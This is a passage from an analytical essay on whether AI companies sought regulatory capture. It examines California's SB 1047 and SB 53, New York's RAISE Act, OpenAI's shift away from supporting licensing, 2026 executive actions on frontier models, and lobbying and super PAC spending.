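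Andreessen Horowitz was right that the draft's definition of a shutdown seemed to include models outside the developer's control, and legislators fixed this. But the firm was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, because the developer's duties fell only on those who trained such a model or did very extensive fine-tuning. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) also warned that the bill would concentrate AI in a few large companies. Mozilla had no portfolio of AI developers like Andreessen Horowitz's, so the worry about open source was not just an argument investors made to protect their interests.

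Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August 2024, calling it a "tough call" and saying he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years, according to Fortune (2024). The bill would have applied to his company xAI if it trained a large enough model, which it plainly intended to do. xAI was also newer than OpenAI and Google and had less revenue to cover the cost. His support is therefore decent evidence of sincerity, though he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed opposing its position.

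### What a moat-seeker would have done

SB 1047 would have given a company like OpenAI fairly good protection from competitors. The bill mostly required things OpenAI said it already did, and it would have been harder on Meta's open models and on challengers just above the $100 million threshold. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, although a closed developer that wanted this protection should have praised it, lobbied to keep the auditor's certificate and asked for lower thresholds.

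Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, argues that this opposition proved critics "exactly wrong" to call the bill a Trojan horse for big AI companies. I think that is right about the bill itself, because it is very hard to believe that OpenAI, Google and Meta were behind a bill that all three tried to stop.

It doesn't follow that these companies had no selfish reasons for their views on regulation. A company might want a regulator that is friendlier, weaker or further away. The comparison between moat-seeking and sincere concern leaves this out, so suppose there are three explanations for a closed developer's conduct and all start out equally likely. With invented numbers, suppose that 30 per cent of moat-seekers would have opposed SB 1047, along with 40 per cent of sincerely worried companies (some would honestly prefer federal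 rules) and 90 per cent of companies that simply wanted light regulation. After seeing a company oppose the bill, the chances become

moat-seeking: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9) = 19 per cent

sincere concern: 0.4 ÷ 1.6 = 25 per cent

light regulation: 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 56 per cent

The opposition therefore makes the moat theory less likely, but it doesn't make it more likely that the developers' support for licensing was sincere. The exact figures don't matter much, as long as a company that dislikes regulation is the most likely to oppose a bill.

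This fits OpenAI better than Google or Meta, which had never asked for a licensing agency and so had less to explain. Judging whether OpenAI honestly preferred federal rules, or only preferred rules that did not yet exist, requires looking at what it did when binding federal rules were on offer. Its 2025 request that federal law override state laws is part of that evidence.

Anthropic's behaviour is harder to classify. It accepted a bill that would have bound it, which counts in its favour, but it already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required. It told Newsom that some competitors had no such plan, that others had been vague about theirs, and that it wanted to extend its own approach across the industry. A company could want this because it believed that safety plans prevent disasters, or because it was paying for a plan and didn't want to compete with companies that weren't.

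### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only large, expensive models, since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on more evidence.

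These reasons don't fit together very well. A law that also covered small models would have been much harder on start-ups, the companies opponents said they wanted to protect. The point about high-risk settings resembles Andrew Ng's argument that governments should regulate uses, and it has the same weakness, since someone building a biological weapon would not register that use.

Newsom didn't accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Astral Codex Ten blames the veto on wealthy donors, particularly the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of anonymous sources and past favours. The veto is still a better candidate for capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything in Congress. A legislature had defined the public interest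 in a detailed bill, several companies had acted to stop it, and it didn't become law. But there isn't good evidence that the companies caused the veto.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models, and Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first, and it took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as a step back from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting.

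The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (Mayer Brown 2025). A *large* frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they don't, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

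SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability or an outside audit, or prohibit the release of dangerous models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that it also doesn't make developers liable for harm that other people do with their models. The law is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
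|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Partly; plans had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Largely; plans must address listed topics |
| No new agency | A new board, with rules written by an existing agency | None; incident reports go to the state's emergency services office |
| Liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks required | No checks |
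| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The law included the major provisions Anthropic had asked for except liability, which could have cost the company a great deal. This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the result, because Wiener had already learned from Newsom's veto of SB 1047 that a stronger bill would fail.

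Other companies were less supportive, even though SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, as opponents. Three more, including the trade association CCIA, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 suggesting that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both, so this would have left California with little to enforce against it, though there is a decent case for sparing companies duplicate paperwork.

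### David Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature and admitted he was deeply afraid.

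Clark replied on X that Anthropic had many start-up customers, and that working with them had persuaded it that simple rules would help, particularly with a threshold to protect small companies. He said that a federal standard would be best, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53 as a light law that would produce useful evidence for one. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei said in a longer statement that harming start-ups would make no sense for a company that sold to tens of thousands of them, and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

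Amodei's point about the exemption is mostly right. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, and hardly any start-up trains a model with 10^26 operations. But ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report when it releases a new model. These reports cover such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so they are unlikely to bankrupt any developer that can afford to train a frontier model.

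The revenue threshold also makes SB 53 a poor barrier to new competitors. Most of the law does not apply to a well-funded challenger that has just built a frontier model and has few sales, but it does apply to Anthropic, whose revenue was already in the billions. SB 1047 would have covered that challenger as soon as its model cost more than $100 million. Sacks could fairly have replied that Anthropic had itself suggested a lower revenue threshold that July, of around $100 million, though even that would have exempted almost every start-up.

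His claim that Anthropic was behind the state laws is weaker still. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Wiener had written SB 1047 before Anthropic agreed to support any version of it, and Anthropic's first letter about the bill probably weakened it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on narrower risks in the previous month. Start-ups might well struggle with dozens of different state laws, but that isn't an objection to SB 53 in particular.

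As for the charge of fear-mongering, Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems might cause accidents, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. He didn't invent the worry to sell Claude, but, as with Altman, this doesn't prove that self-interest played no part in the remedy he supported.

SB 53 did help Anthropic against competitors of its own size, which is a better basis for the accusation than the one Sacks gave. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the law would create a "level playing field" by making voluntary commitments binding, and this most helps companies that were already keeping those commitments. The law also punishes a company for breaking its own plan, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Richard Olney would have understood why companies might like supervision on those terms. If SB 53 shows capture, it is probably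 the corrosive kind, and the companies that fought SB 1047 outright did more to bring it about than Anthropic did.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It is tougher than California's in giving developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and in creating an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee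 them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law but repeated that they wanted a federal one.

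## OpenAI's opposition to government approval of models, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2023 Altman proposed licences for models well beyond GPT-4. By 2025 OpenAI was building such models, so the plan would soon have applied to its own products. By then, however, the company opposed government approval of models.

### The March 2025 submission

When the Trump administration invited ideas for an AI action plan, OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a paper signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. OpenAI proposed that AI companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about new capabilities and risks, and could test models on secure federal premises. Companies that took part would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability.

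Participants would also get relief from state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and gave SB 1047 as an example of what participants should be exempt from, although Newsom had vetoed it nearly six months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. Fortune (2025) contrasted the request with the many times Altman had begged for regulation.

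The 2023 plan would have required a developer to satisfy the government before releasing a powerful model, whereas this proposal offered developers legal protection in return for voluntary cooperation. If the proposal was an attempt at capture, it was the corrosive kind, which weakens regulation. It would have done little to protect OpenAI from American start-ups, because they could join on the same terms.

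The paper's passages on Chinese models are more protectionist than those on regulation. OpenAI warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. It rated DeepSeek's free R1 model as no better than several American ones. It also suggested that countries wanting the easiest access to American chips might have to ban Chinese models that violated privacy and created security risks. The security worry is reasonable, but the ban would also have removed a free competitor from OpenAI's foreign markets.

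### Altman's testimony in May 2025

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (official record, Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes a comparison with 2023, when Altman suggested that an agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards".

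Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman did not correct its two errors. The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release, and SB 1047, which Cruz said had been "overwhelmingly defeated", had passed both houses of California's legislature. Most of Altman's answer was about data, chips and infrastructure, so a charitable listener could conclude that he opposed only a badly run approval process.

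Altman's other answers make that reading harder to support. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether NIST needed to set standards, Altman said he didn't think it was necessary, though it could help. The other three said yes. He told Cruz he was nervous about standards being set too early, and was content for the government to adopt them once the industry had worked them out. In 2023 he had wanted the government to enforce safety standards, so he had retreated on standards as well as licences.

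He did tell Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers expect a safe plane without testing it themselves. The example was odd because an airliner needs a government certificate before it can carry passengers.

In its written answers, OpenAI praised its voluntary testing with the US AI Safety Institute. Asked whether it still kept its commitments to the Biden White House, the company said only that it continued to prioritise safe and transparent development, but it reaffirmed the commitments it had made in Seoul. Altman's testimony hardly touched on AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*.

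Microsoft's Brad Smith testified beside Altman and agreed with him, saying that preapproval requirements "would really slow innovation in the country". Smith's 2023 blueprint had called for such a requirement for the most capable models, and Microsoft and OpenAI had been the two companies that most clearly asked for licences.

### The message to Congress in June 2026

A year later, Altman's position was harder to interpret charitably. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that Altman spent the first week of June in Washington urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. He wanted them to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

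The request for money and scientists has merit whatever its motive, because an agency that can't evaluate a model can't sensibly license one. But under this plan, unlike the one from 2023, government scientists who found that a model was dangerous would have no authority to stop its release.

### Why the position changed

At least five explanations are available, and they make different predictions.

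| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A changed administration | The shift follows the election of November 2024, and reverses if the White House comes to want rules |
| Competition with China | The shift follows DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and OpenAI still accepts approvals that are quick or that bind Chinese models too |
| Experience of how rules are written | OpenAI identifies rules that went wrong and suggests better ones |
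| A stronger market position | Support for licensing fades as OpenAI's lead grows |
| An insincere original proposal | Support disappears once a licence might bind OpenAI, and private papers from 2023 show other aims |

OpenAI apparently stopped pressing for licensing before Donald Trump won the 2024 election and before DeepSeek released R1. Altman was still asking for licences in September 2023. In August 2024, while Joe Biden was president, OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 listed the federal bills it supported, and none of them would have created a licence. OpenAI openly opposed licensing only after the election and R1's release, when, as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out, another party was in power. The election probably explains why Altman was so blunt, but not why OpenAI had already lost interest in licensing. Zvi guessed that Altman was representing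 his business and fitting in with the prevailing mood.

Competition with China is a better argument for a fast approval process than for having none. A licensing requirement could also cover Chinese models sold in the United States, though it could hardly cover free downloads. OpenAI's paper made the fair point that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies. But any company that wanted lighter regulation in 2025 would have mentioned China to this administration, so we can infer little about OpenAI's reasons from the argument.

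Altman attributed the change to experience, telling Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". That experience could have included the EU's proposed clause on human-seeming text, but he gave no example at the hearing, and OpenAI had criticised hardly any specific provision of SB 1047. Someone who had learned that approval rules are often badly drafted might have asked for a narrower rule with a firm deadline.

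The market explanation fits the evidence worst. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by May 2025, so OpenAI was stronger with consumers. But Altman told Cruz that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", and OpenAI wrote in a paper that the lead was narrowing. If OpenAI had wanted licences to hold back rivals, it would have had more reason to want them as that lead shrank.

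The remaining explanation is that OpenAI's support for licensing was insincere. This fits the timing, because OpenAI lost its enthusiasm for licensing future models as those models arrived. But the timing would also fit if OpenAI had sincerely found GPT-4's successors less dangerous than it had feared. Altman's 2015 blog posts make it unlikely that he invented the danger, but they can't show how much he wanted licensing. Internal messages about the decision to drop licensing would be far better evidence, as would any draft licensing bill that OpenAI gave to Congress, but little of this is public.

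The mixed hypothesis also has trouble explaining why OpenAI stopped supporting regulation after it lost political support. OpenAI asked for binding rules again in September 2026, under the same president, which makes simple deference to the administration a less complete explanation. By then, however, the administration had itself begun to intervene in the release of models. The most likely explanation is probably that OpenAI's concern was real but too weak to last when acting on it was unpopular and would have hurt the company.

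### The executive order of June 2026

The administration began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials drafted an executive order on such models, and the White House scheduled a signing in May. According to Lawfare, it cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, and other technology leaders. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the previous autumn.

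Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
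3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order also states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could not have created one by order anyway, because a compulsory permit needs statutory authority and the order cites none.

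The threshold has some advantages over those proposed in 2023. It depends on what a model can do, as Altman had preferred, and the NSA sets it, so companies don't formally write the test. But the tests are classified, so a challenger can't easily know in advance whether its model will be covered, or check whether the NSA treats all companies alike.

The phone calls seem to have been worth making. The May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that some industry officials wanted only 14. Amodei's 2023 figures, which imply that the effective computing power behind frontier models grows 5.7 to 20 times a year, give a rough idea of what the difference meant. The frontier would advance by

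5.7^(90/365) to 20^(90/365) = 1.5 to 2.1 times in 90 days

5.7^(30/365) to 20^(30/365) = 1.15 to 1.28 times in 30 days

A 90-day wait could therefore have left a new model well behind, while a 30-day wait would set it back much less. Jones Walker, a law firm, infers from the cut from 90 days to 30 that the objectors saw the review as a burden on competitiveness. It also notes that the 30 days run up to the model's release to "trusted partners", and that because the order doesn't define this term, developers have considerable control over when the period starts.

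This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than most of OpenAI's requests do, because people in the industry acted and the policy changed soon afterwards. Whether the change harmed the public depends on how much testing the extra 60 days would have allowed. There is also no good evidence that OpenAI made any of the calls. Altman said the final order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare, and Anthropic welcomed it too. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported that OpenAI would comply.

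### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos it sold to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even within the United States. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality. The models became available again on 1 July.

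According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, these rules are a strained fit. The Commerce Department had previously said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Adding model weights to its list of controlled items might have given the department a firmer basis, but the category for them came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

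Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the government's action was apparently triggered by a message from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon develops its own models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so an attempt to sabotage a rival would be a strange explanation. Transformer called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

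The government's motive was also unclear. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, and the administration was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work with the department the day after the government acted against Anthropic in that dispute. Officials may have feared what Mythos could do, but a regulator with published criteria could more easily have shown that it wasn't punishing an enemy.

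### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

The government turned to OpenAI less than two weeks later. On 24 June, Altman told employees that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners, and would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the request followed talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

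OpenAI started the limited preview on 26 June. Altman called this "bad news" on X, and the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to reports on 8 July.

No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen the government take its closest rival's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this implicitly threatened every other developer. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the request to OpenAI settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic or making policy for the whole industry. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the other side of politics from the Center, also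 concluded that the voluntary programme was really compulsory preapproval.

### A licence without rules

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject in October for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had finished but not published. The public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

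Conner's label is mostly right because the government had withdrawn permission from one company and granted it to another, the two main things a licensing agency does. It did so without public criteria, a deadline or an obvious way to appeal. The Center's article warned that a president could use this discretion to give one political party early access to a new model, or delay a competitor of a company his family had invested in. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict dangerous models temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

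Some people in the industry seem to have reached a similar view. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that companies had bet heavily on Trump leaving them alone and that some now missed Biden-style regulation. A statute such as the one Altman described in 2023 could have given OpenAI criteria to meet and a decision it could challenge. Opposing formal approval did not spare companies from approval in June 2026, though it's far from certain that Congress would have passed a better version with their support.

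### Who controlled the gate

Critics had said for three years that licensing would let the largest developers shut out competitors. June 2026 was something like a natural experiment, because a rough form of licensing arrived and affected two of the largest developers first. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its two best models, and OpenAI had to limit its launch for 12 days.

OpenAI may have gained some business from Anthropic while Fable was unavailable, then lost some when its own release was restricted. Neither action covered Google, which was free to sell to both companies' customers. Partners with early access to GPT-5.6 got a head start over ordinary customers, including start-ups that build products on OpenAI's models. RANE thought the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The restrictions also gave customers a reason to prefer open-weight models,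 which a government can't easily withdraw. Without sales figures, the size of these effects is unknown.

The executive branch benefited most clearly, acquiring a power that Congress had never voted to give it. People in the industry had shortened the review in the written order and preserved its promise of no licence, but they could not stop officials from using another law ten days later. That month's evidence suggests that the leading developers influenced the order's wording but did not control government approval of models.

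This counts against the claim that any licence will end up serving incumbents, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2023. A company seeking protection from competitors would have wanted predictable rules that it had helped to write, so it would have disliked this arrangement as much as a sincere company would. OpenAI's private statements to officials between 12 and 24 June, when only Anthropic was under restriction, would be much stronger evidence.

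Informal approval may also suit incumbents better over time. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules, and good relations with officials are valuable under such a system. In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman had called the voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process". The reviewers may have become better at their work. OpenAI may also have been building relationships with them that would get it faster decisions than a newcomer could expect, but outsiders can't check this while the framework remains secret.

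## Lobbying filings, election money and informal influence

US law makes companies disclose some of the money they spend on relations with officials. A company that lobbies the federal government has to file a report every quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last three months of 2025 is fairly typical. It gives OpenAI's total spending, $890,000, and names four lobbyists. It also lists topics such as cybersecurity and copyright, and shows that the lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. It doesn't name any bills, and the form has no box to show whether a company supported or opposed one.

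The form also leaves out a lot of influence. In general, the law treats people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who calls on a few senators usually isn't listed as one. Neither testimony at a hearing nor a response to an official request for public comments counts as lobbying. OpenAI therefore didn't have to report Altman's call for licensing in May 2023 or its own request for relief from state laws in March 2025. Grants to think tanks and universities don't appear on the form either.

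### What the companies spent

The table shows federal lobbying in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft | – | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Google (Alphabet) | – | 14.9 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Meta | – | 24.3 | 26.3 | 13.1 |

Most of these figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2025 and gives percentage changes from 2024, so the comparison starts in 2024 and that year's sums for the three largest companies are approximate. The 2026 figures combine Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (both 2026). Anthropic's 2025 total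 is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Anthropic's figures for 2023 and 2024 are the least certain. They come from PowerMap (2026), which seems to list Meta's 2025 total under the wrong year. Issue One dates Anthropic's first lobbying to March 2024, which casts doubt on the 2023 figure. Counts for other companies also differ. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google and Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet, presumably because Issue One includes more of Alphabet's filings.

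Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. POGO appears to count more broadly than Issue One, so its figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

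Meta, which had opposed special licences, spent over four times as much on lobbying in 2025 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But much of Meta's lobbying did not concern frontier models. In 2026 it lobbied on topics including children's safety online, privacy and encryption, while Microsoft's topics included tax, digital trade and software patents.

Lobbying totals show how much a company cares about government action that could affect it, but not which policies it wants. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among the topics Anthropic lobbied on, all subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. The increase is therefore consistent with seeking regulation that would keep out competitors,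 but also with merely trying to keep government customers.

### The bills they listed

OpenAI first hired federal lobbyists in November 2023, according to Issue One, six months after Altman had asked for a licensing agency. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that one of its early engagements with an outside firm covered four bills:

- the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to computing power and data
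- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, aimed at fake material about candidates
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, on how government agencies use AI
- Senator John Thune's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act

None of the four bills would have created a licence. Thune's came closest, because it would have made companies certify that their highest-risk systems met federal standards, but the companies would have done the certifying themselves. OpenAI could not have listed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, because it was only an outline.

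Later filings are vaguer. The lobbying tracker Legis1 mentions the NO FAKES Act, a bill about AI copies of people's voices and faces, among OpenAI's concerns in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic disclosed lobbying on AI safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. A company could list "AI safety standards" whether it wanted to strengthen them or remove them.

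None of these filings shows a company supporting a licensing bill. This is weak evidence against both original explanations for OpenAI's request, because a company that badly wanted licences, whether out of fear or to hold back rivals, had good reason to find a sympathetic senator and help draft a bill. OpenAI may have tried and failed, but a filing would not necessarily show that.

### Two camps in the 2026 elections

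Election money is easier to interpret because donors have to choose which side to support. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, whereas "dark money" groups can spend on elections without doing so.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to such groups ahead of the November midterms. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. The report describes them as a small group trying to buy favourable policy, and compares their methods with those of the cryptocurrency industry. That is a reasonable complaint about American elections, but the combined total obscures that some of these donors funded opposing sides in the same races.

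OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and Andreessen Horowitz were the main early backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It supports a single national framework for AI and opposes separate state laws. In 2023 Marc Andreessen had accused big companies of using regulation to build a cartel. Two years later his firm was funding the same campaign as OpenAI's president. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders now wanted light rules, since the shared funding is hard to explain if they were still trying to use strict ones to keep out competitors.

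Anthropic funded the other side, giving $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, according to Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. That is more than five times all the federal lobbying in Anthropic's row of the table, so lobbying filings alone leave out most of its political spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is probably true of most of the money but not of Anthropic's donation.

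Issue One reported in 2025 that Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own super PACs, including one for California.

The two camps took opposing sides in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future had made one of the candidates, Alex Bores, its first target. Bores was a member of the New York State Assembly and the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that supported him, and Earle estimates that Anthropic-affiliated groups spent $10 million in total, though such estimates depend on which groups one treats as affiliated. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

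The result is poor evidence of what voters thought about AI safety laws, because some of the advertising against Bores attacked him over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for immigration enforcement, and Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. The race is better evidence about the donors. OpenAI had welcomed the amended RAISE Act the previous December, yet a super PAC that its president, Brockman, helped fund kept campaigning against Bores, who wrote it. Brockman was spending his own money and may honestly prefer federal rules, so one shouldn't treat his donation as a decision by OpenAI. Even so, the RAISE Act required much less of developers than the licence Altman had proposed three years earlier, and one of OpenAI's founders still helped pay for a campaign against the act's sponsor.

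Critics say Anthropic's donations were meant to buy market power. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That is true of some regulation. The RAISE Act, like SB 53, would do little to hold back start-ups but could raise costs for competitors of Anthropic's own size, and $40 million is a small sum for a company worth nearly $1 trillion. The donations are good evidence that Anthropic wanted binding rules of some kind, but not of whether it wanted them mainly for safety or to make its largest rivals bear the same costs. Anthropic made its second donation, of $20 million, in late July, after Bores had lost, so at least one defeat didn't deter it.

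*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee. It also notes that OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation of AI, and that Trump signed an order intended to limit such regulation in December 2025. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's spending on Trump produced clear "returns". The timing is consistent with that claim, but Trump's advisers disliked state AI laws anyway. Six months after the order, the same administration restricted the release of GPT-5.6, so the donation did not exempt OpenAI from government review.

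### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Much influence leaves no financial record, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had observed it. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers promised anonymity, showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

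| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university labs that need computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
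| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates |

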